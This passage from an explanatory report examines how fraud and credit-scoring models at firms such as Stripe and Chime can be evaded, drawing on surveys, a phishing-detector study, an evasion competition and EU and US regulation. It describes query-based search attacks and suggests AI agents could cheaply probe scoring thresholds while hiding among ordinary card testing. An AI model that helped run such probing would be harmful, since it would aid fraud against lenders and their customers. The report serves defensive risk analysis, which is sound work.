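The lending records were more informative because the European bank moved its cutoff on a known date and the extra attempts moved with it. A payment processor could run a similar test by changing its cutoff for a random group of merchants. If fraudsters adapt to the model, the amounts and timing of their attempts should change at those merchants but not at others. The processor would need to keep a record of every refused attempt and the model version that refused it.

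### Why Stripe and Chime replaced boosted trees

Until mid-2022, Radar combined XGBoost with a neural network. Stripe then moved to a neural network alone. Its engineers found XGBoost hard to run in parallel, which slowed retraining, and incompatible at scale with newer methods they wanted to use. Removing XGBoost without other changes would have lowered recall by 1.5%, which they considered unacceptable, so they redesigned the neural network to make up for the loss. Training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours.

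Stripe does not list robustness to manipulation among its reasons. Faster training may still help indirectly, since a firm that can retrain in two hours can respond sooner when fraudsters find a weakness. But the new model isn't necessarily harder to evade. In the simulation by Lunghi and colleagues, a fraudster who learned from declined payments did far better against a neural network than against a random forest.

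Chime, a US financial technology company, made a similar change more recently. Shah and Yang explain in *From Tabular to Transformers* (2026) that its boosted trees relied on totals and averages, which discard the order of events. Three deposits of $50 followed by one of $1,500 have the same average as those deposits in reverse order. Chime now feeds the events themselves into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. On three tasks, including loan default and fraud by account holders, PR-AUC was 13% to 35% higher than with the boosted trees.

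The reasons for this change were again accuracy and the work of designing features. A model that uses the order and spacing of events might be harder to fool, because a fraudster would have to imitate a customer's sequence of events as well as their average. It might also give the fraudster more inputs to exploit. Shah and Yang do not report testing either possibility.

The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered 118 firms, so it gives a broader view of the industry than two firms can. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of use cases and transformers, the next most common type, for 10%. The FCA still presented these results on its survey page in July 2026.

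Among firms that used AI, 72% (roughly 64 firms) said that they monitored "model robustness and stability". The phrase probably covers several practices, such as checking that scores stay steady from month to month or that a model still works in a recession. A firm could truthfully report such monitoring without having searched for the smallest change that flips a decision.

Other answers suggest that many firms would struggle to run such a search. Third parties supplied a third of the use cases, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The exact MILP search and the verifiers need every threshold and leaf value, which a supplier may not share. The lender would then have to use black-box tests or ask the supplier to run the search.

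### Do attackers search systematically?

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* refers to searches that follow the slope of a model's score, which fail on tree ensembles. The relevant question for tree ensembles is whether attackers search systematically, by any method, or just try a few obvious tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of deliberate evasion in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that might have been deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of these used simple tricks, such as a blurred logo, a cropped image or a changed style for the company's name. The rest of the 4,600 looked unlike anything in the training data.

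This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The researchers chose pages that looked to a human like attempts at evasion and that the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would not have included a page that fooled the detector completely. They also acknowledge that nobody can prove how an attacker produced a page without asking the attacker.

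In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and argues that changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. But an attacker without gradients can still search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. Square Attack, which worked well on XGBoost, uses much the same idea.

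Real attackers in lending, such as the European loan officers and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, were looking for weak points by trial and error before AI could help them. In the known cases, though, they changed only a few familiar inputs and watched the result.

AI agents could make such searches much cheaper. A competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed helps to show which costs would fall. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, each of which returned a score. Four teams succeeded completely:

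- The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42.
- The team in second place used 343 queries.
- One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12.
- The team in fourth place used 9,982 queries, probably with software that did most of the work.

The winners used the fewest queries but needed a lot of expert time. An AI agent can now do much of this kind of work, including writing the software for a search. In 2022 the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, said that the search itself took little effort and that most of the effort went into building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace. AI can help with that engineering task, which weakens his reason for treating the threat as a low priority.

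Even with agents, however, stolen cards still cost money and attempts are still limited. The argument about cheap agents is therefore stronger for systems that people can query many times without risk. Some lenders offer an instant eligibility check that leaves no mark on a credit file. If such a check uses the lender's scoring model, the lender should limit how often one person or device can use it and keep every version of the details entered.

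Michael Jabbara, a senior vice president at Visa, said in American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) that criminals can now automate attacks with far less technical skill. Visa's next report, on the first half of 2026, found that AI makes existing schemes faster and more precise but doesn't create entirely new kinds of fraud, according to a summary by the French financial site ABC Bourse (2026). Criminals also use AI to automate reconnaissance and find vulnerabilities. In Open Banking (2026), UK banks similarly describe fraud as growing more sophisticated without changing fundamentally.

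These accounts describe general trends rather than particular attacks on a scoring model. None describes an agent that worked out the thresholds of a credit or fraud model and then used them. So far, people have carried out the documented searches of that kind.

The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that none has occurred. An agent that spreads its queries over thousands of stolen cards would look much like ordinary card testing, and a processor that blocked it would have little reason to investigate what the agent was trying to learn. Firms also seldom publish such incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures for the word "evasion" and found two results.

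Academic research can do little to fill the gap. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 89% considered only neural networks and 20% experimented on real systems. Four years later, Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI found that researchers had still tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks.

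### What the law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which covers evasion. The Act does not specify how large a manipulation a model must withstand or set a minimum verified accuracy, so a lender has to justify its own choice of test.

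The same entry in the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have to show that its loan model resists manipulation without having to show the same for its card-fraud model, which professional criminals are much more likely to attack. Banks still have a reason to protect their fraud models, because they lose money when those models fail. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

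In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They told banks to have independent staff challenge each model, to check how it behaves over a range of inputs, including extreme ones, and to keep monitoring it in use. An exact search for decision flips would fit well into such a review, but the guidance did not call for one.

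In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also entitles refused applicants to the specific main reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the score was too low. Honest applicants need this information to improve their chances, but it also helps those who want to misstate their details.

In the small loan model, the lender might tell the applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 that income was too low and utilisation too high. The applicant then knows which inputs to change and in which direction, but not that the thresholds are 40 and 60. Giving reasons should therefore reduce a lender's accuracy less than disclosing the whole formula did in the Kenyan experiment.
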